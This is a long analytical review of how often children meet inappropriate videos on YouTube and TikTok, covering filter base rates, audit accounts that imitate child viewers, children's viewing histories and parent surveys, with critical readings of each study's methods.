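The researchers' system splits the work among four AI agents. One generates questions about possible risks, another answers them from the video's frames, a third decides whether there is enough evidence, and the last writes a report. The system can also consult written guidance from experts and notes on earlier cases. The full setup nearly doubled the score of the small model it runs on, and most of the gain came from the repeated questions.

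The system missed a problem in one video because the only sign of it flashed by too quickly to appear clearly in the 64 evenly spaced frames it takes from each video. In a ten-minute cartoon, that would be about one frame every nine seconds, so a three-second shot of a stabbing would have roughly a one in three chance of being sampled. Examining more frames would help but would take more computing power. In another case, the system mistook a cartoon pig's stiff movements for abnormal behaviour, the kind of error that would remove harmless animation from a children's app.

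These scores measure how well a model identifies the risks in a video, which is harder than deciding whether to block it. A model that confuses two kinds of risk loses points even if either would justify blocking. The test also leaves out AI-generated videos whose makers did not disclose the use of AI. In July, even the best model tested was far from finding every risk without false alarms, though newer models may do better.

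Nobody can rank all these systems by their published figures, because each study used different videos and a different definition of inappropriate content. None of the studies tested YouTube's own filter, which can draw on far more data.

### A good filter and a large library

Even a very good filter leaves many inappropriate videos in a large library because of the base rate, the share of videos that are inappropriate before filtering. The example below uses invented numbers.

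Suppose a platform starts with 100,000 videos, of which 1% are inappropriate. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Suitable | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The filter is right about 95% of the videos. Yet about 85% of what it blocks is suitable, and 100 inappropriate videos remain. (A filter that blocked nothing would be right 99% of the time, which is why accuracy alone says so little.)

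About one surviving video in 940 is inappropriate. If a child watches 50 of the survivors a week, chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one inappropriate video is

1 − (1 − 100/94,150)⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

in a week, and about 94% over a year of 2,600 videos. YouTube could therefore say truthfully that inappropriate videos are very rare in such an app, while most parents could say just as truthfully that their child had come across one.

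The platform can make the filter stricter, but this will usually exclude more videos that are suitable for children. It can also improve the pool of videos being filtered, for example by removing disturbing videos from the main site first.

| Invented case | Inappropriate videos missed | Suitable videos blocked | Chance in a week | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 100 | 4,950 | 5% | 94% |
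| Stricter filter that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 20% | 10 | 19,800 | 0.6% | 28% |
| Original filter, with only 0.1% of the pool inappropriate | 10 | 4,995 | 0.5% | 24% |

Using a cleaner pool of videos protects the child slightly better than using a stricter filter, and it blocks far fewer suitable videos. Cartoon makers lose their audience in the app when a filter wrongly blocks their work, so a platform has a commercial reason to limit false alarms as well as a duty to limit misses.

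Nobody outside YouTube knows the real numbers. In the invented example, inappropriate videos make up a smaller share of what passes the filter than of the feed in TikTok's Kids Mode, where Figueira and colleagues judged nearly 2% of the videos inappropriate. The example assumes that 1% of all videos are inappropriate, which is close to the share of Elsagate-related videos that Papadamou and colleagues' classifier flagged. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of suitable videos would flag about that many in a library with no inappropriate videos.

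Rewatching videos lowers the risk. If the child has already safely watched 40 of the 50 weekly videos, only 520 a year are new, and the yearly chance falls from 94% to about 42%.

### Why the draw is not random

The calculation assumes that every video that passes the filter is equally likely to appear on the child's screen. But a recommender system shows some videos millions of times and others hardly ever, so a child's risk depends on how often it recommends the unsuitable videos that the filter missed.

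If the missed videos in the example appeared twice as often as the average video that passed the filter, the weekly chance would rise to about 10% and the yearly chance to more than 99%. If they appeared only a tenth as often, the yearly chance would fall to about 24%. The conspiracy videos of 2018, which YouTube said averaged just over 100 views each in YouTube Kids, were closer to the second case.

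The first case is a concern for imitation cartoons. Those that get past a filter are likely to be the ones that most resemble suitable cartoons, and this resemblance can also lead a recommender system to place them beside the originals. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bredius (2025) notes that inappropriate videos still appear in search results and recommendations on YouTube and YouTube Kids, "sometimes even at the top of the list".

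Ranking also spreads the risk unevenly among children. A child who watches one imitation to the end may be recommended more from the same channel, while one who watches only official episodes may never see any. The average number of inappropriate videos per child could be the same as under a random draw, but fewer children would see them, and those who did would see several.

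## Audits that imitate a child's viewing

Researchers estimate how often platforms recommend unsuitable videos to children by using audit accounts, which imitate a child's viewing and record the recommendations. Their estimates range from about one unsuitable video in 500 to one in three, largely because they imitated children of different ages and habits, tested different products, and used different definitions of unsuitable.

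### How an audit works

Researchers can imitate a child viewer by entering a child's birth date when they open an account, or by leaving the age out and making the account behave like a child's, for example by playing ten cartoons. Figueira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the ordinary TikTok app in which child-like behaviour alone led accounts to receive more child-directed videos.

The researchers then set a rule for what the account does, such as scrolling, searching or clicking a random suggestion. They record the videos that appear, and people or software judge each one. The New York Times reporters who scrolled through Shorts in 2026 did much the same by hand.

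Audit accounts have no tastes of their own, which makes them easier to compare. If two accounts differ only in what they have watched, any difference in their recommendations comes from that history or from chance. But an account that clicks at random doesn't imitate how a four-year-old picks garish thumbnails, gets frightened, or asks for the same song repeatedly.

### Random walks from a cartoon search

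In 2019, Papadamou and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind, using their own classifier to judge the videos. They studied YouTube's main site because YouTube had no interface for collecting videos from YouTube Kids.

The researchers simulated a toddler who searched for a phrase, opened one of the top ten results at random, and then chose at random from the recommended videos until this random walk reached ten hops. They repeated the walk 100 times for each phrase. The simulated toddler had no viewing history, so the recommendations reflected the current video rather than personal habits.

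Some of the phrases, such as "tom and jerry episode", came from a forum about ordinary cartoons. Of the walks that began with these, 1.3% included at least one video that the classifier flagged as inappropriate. Other phrases came from the Elsagate forum, with the inappropriate words removed, and 3.5% of the walks that began with them included a flagged video. When the team grouped the phrases by subject, the share of walks with a flagged video was 3.2% for Elsa and Spider-Man, 2.9% for Peppa Pig, 1.0% for "Finger Family" and 0.5% for other cartoons.

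The paper's abstract overstates the 3.5% figure by saying that toddlers who browse at random are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. Later summaries often leave out where the walks began. For example, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* gives 3.5% as the risk for toddlers watching child-friendly videos on YouTube. But the figure applies only to walks that began from the cleaned Elsagate searches, and a search that pairs Elsa with Spider-Man probably favours imitations even if it contains no rude words.

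Most of the flagged videos appeared at the first hop. For Peppa Pig, the first hop accounted for 2.3 of the 2.9 percentage points. The paper does not make clear whether this hop is the search result itself or the first recommendation after it. If it is the search result, then YouTube's search caused most of the Peppa Pig cases, rather than its recommendations.

The number could also depend on very few videos. There were nine Peppa Pig phrases, so the walks started from at most 90 search results. Each result would start about ten of the 900 walks, so two bad results would be enough to produce 2.2%.

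### Do unsuitable videos lead to more of the same?

Papadamou and colleagues also mapped the recommendations among the hundreds of thousands of videos they had collected, following up to ten links from each video. They published the number of links between appropriate and inappropriate videos, which makes it possible to work out how often a random click would lead to an inappropriate one. For the Elsagate-related videos, the calculation is

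after an appropriate video: 5,951 / (917,319 + 5,951) ≈ 0.64%

after an inappropriate video: 478 / (14,202 + 478) ≈ 3.3%

The same calculation for two of the other collections gives a similar pattern.

| Collection | Next video inappropriate, after an appropriate one | Next video inappropriate, after an inappropriate one | Next video inappropriate, after any video | Share of the whole collection that was inappropriate |
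|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsagate-related | 0.64% | 3.3% | 0.69% | 1.05% |
| Other children's videos | 0.26% | 4.5% | 0.27% | 0.45% |
| Random videos | 0.53% | 9.5% | 0.59% | 0.72% |

A toddler who had reached an inappropriate Elsagate-related video was about five times as likely to get another one next. But nearly 97% of the recommendations from such videos led to ones that the classifier considered appropriate. These results support the idea that unsuitable videos cluster together, but not that a child who opens one will get stuck among them. Some of the clustering may also be an error, since a classifier that misjudges one cartoon will probably misjudge similar cartoons linked to it.

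The last two columns are some evidence against the criticism that YouTube's recommendations favour inappropriate videos. In each collection, inappropriate videos made up a smaller share of the links' destinations than of the collection itself. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had found most of the collection by following recommendations, and the map counts every link equally, however many children follow it.

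At a rate of 0.64% per step, about 6% of ten-step walks would be expected to include an inappropriate video, and at 0.26%, about 2.6% would. The live walks produced roughly half the expected number. This may be partly because the walks moved away from the riskier videos near the search results, which would fit the fall in flagged videos after the first hop.

Other early studies also had mixed results. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, covers four studies of videos unsafe for children, including this one. One of the others found that steps from safe to unsafe videos were rare but steps from one unsafe video to another were common. In another, Stöcker and Preuss simulated viewers and concluded that unsuitable recommendations were an unintended side effect of the system, for which they particularly blamed autoplay.

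### The videos that the classifier missed

All of these percentages depend on a classifier that missed many disturbing videos. To check it, Papadamou and colleagues watched all 338 videos it had flagged during the walks and found that 286 (84.6%) were disturbing. They also watched a sample of 300 from the 176,619 videos it had classified as appropriate, and report that 1.6% of the sample, or about five videos, were disturbing.

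If the rate of five disturbing videos in 300 held across all the videos the classifier had passed, it missed nearly 3,000 disturbing videos and found only about one in ten.

The share of walks affected would also be much higher than 3.5%. If every step had an independent 1.6% chance of leading to a missed disturbing video, the share of ten-step walks that included at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰ ≈ 15%

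This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on five videos. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 3.9%, which would put the share of walks between about 5% and a third.

The 15% estimate is probably too high because it assumes independence. If disturbing videos cluster, fewer walks will contain them, with several in each. The researchers also appear to have drawn the sample from all the walks, including those that began with uncleaned Elsagate phrases, so the rate after a search for Tom and Jerry may be much lower. Some of the five videos may also have been disturbing only by the researchers' strict definition. The published 3.5% still seems too low for the searches it describes, but nobody can say by how much.

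### What happens when the account follows the recommendations

Real accounts build up a viewing history, so simulating a toddler without one is a simplification. *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings*, published in May 2023 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested what happens when a child follows YouTube's suggestions.

The researchers created two accounts for nine-year-old boys, linked to a parent's account, and two for 14-year-olds. Each account watched at least 100 videos of people playing video games, liked every one, and played the whole list three times. The younger boys' list included *Roblox* and *Lego Star Wars*, while the older boys' list was mainly shooting games such as *Halo*. One account of each age then watched 50 of the videos YouTube recommended, and the other watched none. Throughout November 2022, the researchers logged the recommendations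 on each account's home page.

| Age on the account | Real-firearms videos recommended, account that watched none | Real-firearms videos recommended, account that watched 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 | 382 |
| 14 | 172 | 1,325 |

The active accounts received about 11 times as many firearms videos at age nine and eight times as many at 14. Some were product reviews, but others showed what a powerful rifle does to a model of a human head or explained how to convert a pistol to automatic fire. YouTube also recommended *My Friend Dahmer*, a film about a serial killer's youth, to both nine-year-old accounts. The film is rated R in the United States, but the error began with YouTube's own film channel, which had listed it as PG.

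YouTube objected that the group had not reported the total number of recommendations or whether the accounts used YouTube's supervision tools. The missing total is a real gap, since the group says only that each account received thousands of recommendations. Firearms videos would make up about a quarter of the active 14-year-old account's recommendations if it received 5,000, but only about 7% if it received 20,000. The log also counted repeats, including one video that appeared 22 times on that account's home page. The objection about supervision also has some merit, since the report does not specify which content level the nine-year-olds' accounts used.

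Neither objection explains the difference between the active and inactive accounts, unless YouTube showed the active ones many more videos of every kind. More seriously, the group does not explain how it chose the 50 videos. If the researchers picked many with guns in them, the audit shows that YouTube gives viewers more of what they watch, which nobody disputes. A random selection would show that ordinary gaming fans can end up watching videos of real weapons by accepting suggestions. The audit also used only one account in each condition, although the difference was large at both ages.

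High view counts do not explain every unsuitable recommendation. YouTube recommended a video of a school massacre staged in *Grand Theft Auto* to both accounts that imitated 14-year-olds, although the video had received only about 800 views in six years.

A newer test on TikTok also compared recommendations before and after an account's behaviour changed. According to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, researchers created accounts for 13-year-old boys and later made the accounts behave as if their users were becoming more anxious about their bodies. The accounts then received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm. The page does not give the underlying numbers, so the rate could still have been low. By the researchers' count, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour.

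### Scrolling as a 13-year-old

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* compares accounts by age instead of by viewing history. The researchers opened four accounts on YouTube, four on TikTok and two on Instagram. Half had a stated age of 13 and half a stated age of 18. Each account played 300 short videos in English, 3,000 in all, for about 20 seconds each. The YouTube videos came from the Shorts feed.

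Half of the YouTube and TikTok accounts, and both Instagram accounts, only scrolled. The others scrolled through 100 videos, searched for everyday words such as "football", scrolled through another 100, searched for riskier words such as "fasting" or "fake ID", and scrolled through the last 100. The table shows the share of YouTube and TikTok videos that the researchers judged harmful.

| Platform and behaviour | Age 13 | Age 18 |
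|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15% | 8.17% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8% | 8.33% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |

YouTube showed the younger account its first harmful video after 3 minutes and 6 seconds of scrolling, at about the tenth video. The paper reports this time as an average, but it lists only one account with that age and behaviour.

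YouTube showed nearly twice as many harmful videos to the 13-year-old's account that only scrolled as to the 18-year-old's. The researchers suggest that younger users may receive more extreme videos because they engage with them more. Both accounts watched every video for 20 seconds, so this could explain the difference only if YouTube was predicting the tastes of 13-year-olds from other users.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the age groups than the paper suggests. The 13-year-old account that later searched also spent its first 100 videos just scrolling, and only about 7% of those were harmful. So two accounts with the same age and behaviour differed by about as much as the two age groups. The times to the first harmful video have the same problem. The paper reports that searching cut this time on YouTube from 3:06 to 1:28, but at 1:28 that account had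 not yet searched for anything. Because the audit used only one account in each condition, it cannot separate the effect of age from chance.

The counting also raises smaller doubts. A rate of 8.17% would mean 24.5 videos out of 300, so the researchers must have averaged two counts or used another total, but they do not explain which. One person rated each video, and a second checked it only if the first had marked it as harmful. Disagreements could go to a third and then a fourth rater. This procedure catches false alarms but not harmful videos that the first rater missed, so it tends to make the rates too low.

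The paper's broad definition of harm, by contrast, raises the share of videos counted as harmful. It includes misinformation, spam and fraud as well as violence and sex, and nearly all the harmful videos on the younger YouTube account were of low severity. Examples of low severity include a comedian's jokes about revolution and a parody podcast that mimicked a controversial online figure. Videos of medium or high severity made up at most 0.5% of that account's feed. Low-severity videos still matter for younger children, since a car crash that bores a 13-year-old could terrify a toddler.

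The researchers chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings to imitate a teenager with inattentive parents. The 15% figure therefore does not apply to stricter supervised accounts or to YouTube Kids.

### Eating disorder videos in 2024 and 2026

Campaigners have repeated one audit of YouTube after two years, so its results can be compared over time. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), one in three videos that YouTube recommended to a simulated 13-year-old girl contained harmful eating disorder content. Those videos had an average of 388,000 views, far fewer than the billions that the biggest children's videos collect.

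In the organisation's new test, *Up Next*, published in July 2026, the share had fallen to one in nine. The test again used accounts for imaginary 13-year-old girls, this time in the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). The organisation also found that YouTube's panels offering help in a crisis did not consistently appear where viewers needed them most.

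These rates apply to a girl who has already shown an interest in the subject. Sabah's *YouTube yasak dinlemiyor* (2026) describes the simulated girl as watching videos about unhealthy diets and body image for the first time. The organisation's campaign page, *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, omits that condition and presents one in nine as the rate for recommendations to young girls. The rates would presumably be far lower for a girl who watches football or baking videos.

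The fall from 33% to 11% is encouraging and, if the organisation used the same method both times, probably too large to be due to chance alone. Its cause is less certain. British and European regulators began enforcing new online safety laws between the two tests, but YouTube was already acting against such videos at the time of the earlier test, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026). The organisation concludes only that regulation and YouTube's measures may be improving safety, as Howse (2026) reports in *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content*.

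### Inside TikTok's Kids Mode

Of these audits, only the study of TikTok's Kids Mode tested a separate mode built for children under 13. It found nine inappropriate videos among 485.

In most of the nine videos, the pictures were harmless but the music had sexual or profane lyrics. One video had sexually explicit text on the screen. TikTok had filed the videos under headings such as "Scenery & Plants", "Sports" and "Pets". When Figueira and colleagues ran the written descriptions through an OpenAI moderation model, it flagged nothing as inappropriate. A filter that relied on pictures and descriptions would have missed most of these videos.

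The rate of inappropriate videos depends on whether one counts different videos, showings or sessions. The nine inappropriate videos were 1.9% of the different videos but accounted for only 15 of the 1,471 showings, or 1.0%. A parent may care more about sessions. Eighteen of the accounts each recorded about 50 videos, enough for roughly 25 minutes of viewing, and seven of them were shown one inappropriate video. These seven cases are not independent, because some of the accounts ran at the same time and received many of the same videos, but they show how a rate of 1% can still affect a large share of sessions.

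The researchers found no statistically significant differences between accounts of different ages, but there were so few inappropriate videos that the test could have missed a moderate difference. The stock of videos was so small that one account saw repeats after an average of 373 videos. That should make checking much easier, since a few days of listening would probably have caught most of the lyrics.

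### Thumbnails after a child's search

YouTube shows its recommendations as thumbnails, so a child can see a frightening image without playing the video. For *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (2024), a University of Michigan study, Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues entered 12 search terms popular with children, including "memes", "Minecraft" and "Fortnite", and captured the thumbnails recommended at the end of each video, 2,880 in total.

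More than half of the thumbnails had a shocking, dramatic or outrageous message, according to the university's summary, Mostafavi's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*. A little under a third showed violence, peril or pranks, and 29% had "creepy, bizarre and disturbing" images. A thumbnail could belong to more than one group.

These rates are among the highest in the audits, but they do not mean that 29% of the videos were unsuitable. Uploaders design thumbnails to look more dramatic than the videos, and a monster in *Minecraft* could count as peril. The search terms also suit a ten-year-old better than a preschooler. The study did not compare these thumbnails with others, such as those recommended after adults' searches, so it cannot show that searches based on children's interests lead to especially lurid suggestions.

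Counting thumbnails measures something the other audits miss, which is the screen of alternatives a child sees before choosing a video. A random walk records only the videos that the account opens. If 29% of thumbnails are disturbing and a screen shows ten, a child will see about three disturbing thumbnails per screen on average, even if every video the child plays is harmless.

### Whether watching good cartoons helps

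Parents often assume that a child who watches enough suitable videos will be recommended more of them. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit in Kyrgyzstan, tested a similar assumption about language. In earlier fieldwork, parents in the capital, Bishkek, had complained that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. The audit used automated viewers to check whether they were right.

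Each simulated viewer watched about five minutes of each of ten videos chosen to suit a child or an adult who preferred Kyrgyz or Russian. It then browsed for eight steps while the researchers recorded the top six recommendations at each step. They ran 41 to 47 trials for each of the four types of viewer. Two assistants in Bishkek independently labelled the languages in every video, and a third settled disagreements.

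Adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos kept receiving Kyrgyz videos, and both groups of Russian viewers received Russian ones. But the child who had watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than a new viewer who had watched nothing.

YouTube may simply have too few Kyrgyz cartoons to recommend, and Escher and colleagues did not measure whether any video was suitable. The result is still a warning to parents, because the software may have inferred from the ten cartoons that the viewer was a child who liked cartoons, without accounting for the language, which mattered most to the family. A parent who plays only gentle, slow-paced programmes could likewise get recommendations for cartoons that are neither, though nobody has tested that.

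Sharing a device with an adult was one strategy that reduced the proportion of Russian videos, which confirms that one person's viewing can change what another is offered. Sharing could just as easily lead to a child being shown more unsuitable videos.

Escher and colleagues did not enter ages in account settings because earlier audits of YouTube had found no significant effect from doing so. That finding is another reason for caution about the gap between ages 13 and 18, although a 13-year-old's account now comes with parental settings that an adult's lacks.

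### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | Viewer imitated | Where | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadamou and colleagues | Toddler with no history | YouTube search, then recommendations | Videos flagged by a classifier | 1.3% or 3.5% of ten-step walks; 0.19% of videos |
| Figueira and colleagues | Child aged 3, 7 or 11 | TikTok's Kids Mode | Sexual, violent, obscene, scary or mature material | 1.0% of showings |
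| *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* | 13-year-old who only scrolls | YouTube's Shorts feed | A broad list of harms, including spam | 15% of videos |
| MLex, on the 2026 test | 13-year-old girl watching diet videos | YouTube recommendations | Harmful eating disorder content | One recommendation in nine |
| Radesky and colleagues | Child searching for games and memes | Suggestions at the end of YouTube videos | Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 29% of thumbnails |
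| Tech Transparency Project | Gaming fans aged 9 and 14 | YouTube home page | Real firearms | 34 to 1,325 videos in 30 days; share unknown |
| Escher and colleagues | Kyrgyz- or Russian-speaking child | YouTube home page, search and browsing | Language only | No rate of unsuitable videos |

The definition of harm may explain more of the gap than anything else. The two teams applied different standards, one to a teenager's feed and the other to a feed for children under 13. Without the low-severity videos, the 15% for the Shorts feed drops to 0.5% or less. That is below the rate in TikTok's Kids Mode, but because the standards differ, it doesn't mean the ordinary Shorts feed is safer for a small child.

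Whether a video is unsuitable depends on the child's age. A firearms review may be acceptable for some 14-year-olds but not for any four-year-old, so researchers who judged the same feed for both ages would find different rates of unsuitable videos.

The simulated viewer's behaviour also strongly affects the results. The Tech Transparency Project's results differed by a factor of eight or more depending on whether its accounts watched the recommended videos, and the eating disorder test began with diet videos. Papadamou and colleagues' simulated toddler kept no viewing history. If it had, a single imitation might have influenced the rest of that walk and many later ones.

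The product a child uses also matters, but these audits cannot measure how much, because no team applied the same definition of harm to both a family mode and the ordinary app. None of the audits tested YouTube Kids, which YouTube recommends for the youngest viewers. The nearest substitute is TikTok's Kids Mode, but its small selection of videos makes it a poor guide to an app with millions.

### Which audits isolate the effect of recommendation

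Measuring the effect of recommendations requires comparing a viewer who receives the platform's choices with a similar viewer whose videos are chosen in some other way. None of these audits makes that comparison directly.

Escher and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, with dozens of trials for each type of viewer and new viewers as a baseline. Their design isolates the effect of watch history on recommendations, but they studied language. The Tech Transparency Project studied a subject much closer to unsuitable videos and isolated the effect of accepting YouTube's suggestions, but it used only one account in each condition. Both audits support the view that recommendations respond strongly to what an account watches. Neither can show whether the software would have offered fewer unsuitable videos if it had ranked videos by something other than engagement.

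Papadamou and colleagues' link counts allow a weaker test, comparing recommendations with the pool they came from. This comparison suggests that YouTube's recommendations in 2018 and 2019 led to inappropriate videos somewhat less often than random draws from that pool would have. The audits of Kids Mode, thumbnails and teenagers' feeds measure what reached the screen, but include no comparison to show how much of it the ranking caused.

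Researchers could run a better audit without YouTube's cooperation. They could open the same Peppa Pig episode from many new accounts, record the sidebar recommendations, and draw an equal number of videos at random from the search results for "Peppa Pig". Reviewers who did not know where each video came from would then judge whether it was suitable for a four-year-old. If the sidebar had more unsuitable videos than the random sample, recommendation would be adding to the risk already present in search.

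## Studies of real children: viewing records, surveys and experiments

Real children, unlike audit accounts, ignore some suggestions, search for favourites and watch beside parents or older siblings. Their viewing histories on YouTube's main site often include violent or frightening videos, most of them recordings of video games rather than imitation cartoons. There is much less evidence about how the children reached these videos or whether watching them does lasting harm.

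### The viewing histories of 183 children

*Young Kids and YouTube* (Radesky, Schaller and colleagues, 2020), a study by Common Sense Media and the University of Michigan, examined videos watched by children aged eight or under. In late March 2020, parents copied links to their child's most recently watched videos from YouTube's history page. The team used ten videos from each of 183 children and, after removing duplicates and videos that were no longer available, had 1,639 to examine.

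To take part, a child had to watch YouTube's main site at least once a week on a signed-in account. About half of the children also used YouTube Kids, but the study did not examine what they watched there. The families were also atypical, since 68% had household incomes above $75,000.

Trained coders rated most kinds of content as absent, mild or major. Mild violence could be cartoonish, so that column includes material that many parents would accept.

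| Content | Mild or limited | Major or persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 16% of videos | 14% |
| Frightening scenes or themes | 14% | 4% |
| Bad language | 12% | 6% |
| Sexual content | 4% | 2% |
| Alcohol, drugs or smoking | 3% | 2% |

The coders found bullying, cruel pranks or similar behaviour, which they did not grade, in 20% of videos. Many of these videos also contained physical violence. The coders judged 27% of all the videos to be for older audiences, mostly teenagers.

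The most extreme violence was in recordings of people playing video games. In one, the player took hostages in a bank and shot them at close range. Many of the frightening videos showed horror games, including altered versions in which familiar cartoon characters were villains. These resemble the disturbing videos of 2017, but the study had no separate category for such imitations, so it cannot show how common they were.

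One of the images most like Elsagate was in an advertisement beside a video for preschoolers. It showed an altered Peppa Pig with crossed-out eyes who had fallen off a bicycle. The coders watched the videos months after the children did, so the child who watched this one may have seen a different advertisement.

The percentages are shares of videos, not of children. The 58 videos with major frightening content could have come from as few as six children's lists, or from nearly a third of the children if each had watched only one. The true share is probably lower than that, because most children watched only one kind of video, and a child who liked horror games would have had several on their list.

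The rates could be too low because 55 videos had disappeared before the coders reached them, some perhaps for breaking YouTube's rules, and because the coders skimmed parts of the longest videos.

Older siblings' viewing could make the rates too high. Boys under three often had gaming videos in their histories, which the researchers suspect an older child had watched. A later reanalysis of the 47 children under three found more violent videos in babies' histories than in two-year-olds'. Babies do not choose gaming videos, so some of the histories probably show what someone else in the household was watching.

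Common Sense Media later published a study of race in videos that children had watched. Among videos watched by children aged eight and under, bullying or similar behaviour appeared in 27% of those with prominent characters of colour and 16% of those with prominent white characters. These figures suggest that such behaviour was still common, although the study was not designed to estimate how often children come across unsuitable videos.

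### How the children reached the videos

A viewing history shows which videos played but not whether the child searched for each one, tapped a suggestion or let autoplay start it. Radesky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study.

The researchers noticed that the viewing lists were repetitive. One child had watched nine videos in a row about vending machines made of Lego, and another had watched ten about the same college mascot. The researchers suspect that the children were following recommendations, which offer more of whatever a viewer has just watched. In Mostafavi's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*, Radesky warns that this could keep children "in the same loop of suboptimal content". The researchers may well be right, but a child who loves vending machines could also have asked a parent to search for each video. YouTube could check which explanation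 is correct, because it records where each play began.

Parents also reported watching 77% of the adult videos with their child, compared with 44% of the videos for teenagers. Some children may therefore have seen adult videos because a parent had put them on. The videos for teenagers are more worrying, because children watched most of them without a parent and 70% contained physical violence. Parents may have exaggerated how often they joined in.

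The histories offer little support for the idea that children meet unsuitable videos because those videos have the most views.

| Intended audience | Median views per video |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 30.8 million |
| About 5 to 8 | 6.3 million |
| Tweens and teenagers | 3.3 million |
| Adults | 3.0 million |
| Everyone | 1.8 million |

Ranking these videos by view count would put most of the nursery rhymes first but push down harmless videos for a general audience, such as craft lessons and animal clips, so neither a high nor a low count is a good guide to suitability. YouTube's recommendations can favour popular videos without favouring unsuitable ones. In *Many Turn to YouTube for Children’s Content, News, How-To Lessons*, Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018) simulated viewers who started from popular channels. Average views rose from about 8 million for the first video to nearly 30 million for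 the first recommendation, and the most frequently recommended video was a children's animation.

In the University of Michigan thumbnail audit, 29% of the images were disturbing, but only 18% of the videos in these histories had any frightening content and 4% had a lot. The two studies differ, but the gap may also be because children avoid thumbnails that scare them.

### What parents report

Surveys cover many more families than viewing histories do. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* surveyed 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 and under in May 2025. Of these parents, 85% said their child watched YouTube, and 51% said their child watched it daily.

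YouTube use has grown fastest among the youngest children. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of children under two who ever watched it rose from 45% to 62%, and the share who watched daily from 24% to 35%. Among children aged two to four, daily viewing rose from 38% to 51%.

The 2025 report has no figure for unsuitable videos, so Pew's most recent one is from 2020. *Parental views about YouTube* (Auxier, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that 46% of parents whose child watched YouTube said the child had encountered videos inappropriate for their age. The share was 28% for children aged 4 and under and 56% for those aged 5 to 11. Smith and colleagues had reported an overall share of 61% in 2018.

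The fall from 61% to 46% does not necessarily show an improvement, because the two surveys used different questions. In 2018, parents answered a question about content "unsuitable for children" after a question about all their children aged 11 or younger. In 2020, parents with several children answered about one child chosen at random.

That change alone could account for the gap. Suppose each child has a 46% chance of having met an inappropriate video, independently of any brothers and sisters. A parent of two would then have a 71% chance of being able to report at least one case:

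1 − (1 − 0.46)² ≈ 71%

If half of the parents had one child in the age range and half had two, about 58% would say yes, which is close to the 2018 result. Siblings often watch together, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but it is large enough that the two surveys can't be treated as evidence of a trend.

Both surveys recorded whether a child had ever seen such a video, so a child who saw one video of a car crash three years ago counts the same as one who watches gore every week. Older children have also had more years in which to see one. If the younger children in the 2020 survey had been watching for two years on average and the older ones for seven, and each year 15% of those who had not yet seen an inappropriate video saw their first, the totals would be 28% of younger children and 68% of older ones. The actual figure for older children was 56%, so the survey gives no reason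 to think that they are at greater risk in any one year.

Parents can report only the videos they know about. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation* describes an experiment in which children aged four to six spent time with a parent in a playroom, once with toys and once with their favourite tablet games. With the tablet, the children often hunched over the screen so that the parent could not see it, and the parent was more likely to look bored or wander off. In the viewing-history study, 11% of parents were surprised by what they found in their child's list.

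Parents' memories of how long their children use devices are also unreliable. Radesky, Weeks and colleagues (2020), in *Young Children's Use of Smartphones and Tablets*, compared parents' estimates with records from the devices of children aged three to five. About 36% of parents underestimated how long their child used the device and 35% overestimated it. The records listed the apps the children used but not the videos they watched.

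Some parents may also be reluctant to admit a lapse. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), a third of parents felt at least somewhat judged by others for how they managed their child's screen time. On the other hand, a parent who disapproves of toy advertisements may report them as inappropriate, and that answer counts the same as a report of a video showing a stabbing.

In a survey by Auxier and colleagues, 65% of parents were at least somewhat concerned about the videos YouTube recommended to their child. Parents of children under five were less concerned than parents of older children, even though younger children are probably easier to frighten.

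### What children say upsets them

The best-known answers from children come from EU Kids Online, a European research network. *In Their Own Words* (Livingstone, Kirwil and colleagues, 2014) analysed what 9,904 children aged 9 to 16 wrote when asked what would bother people about their age on the internet. Of those who named a risk, 22% mentioned pornography and 18% violent content. Of those who linked a risk to a particular kind of site, about a third named video-sharing sites such as YouTube.

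Children answered in their own words, so they could raise things that adults had not thought to ask about. But the question covered other children as well as themselves, and a child might mention pornography after hearing about it at school. The answers therefore show what children consider upsetting, but not how many had seen it. The network collected the answers in 2010, before endless feeds of short videos.

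Ofcom has asked more directly about children's experiences. In its 2022 report on children's media use, 36% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they had seen something "worrying or nasty" online in the past year. Because the question covers only the past year, its results are easier to compare over time than Pew's. But it asks about the whole internet, so a nasty message from a classmate counts as much as a frightening video.

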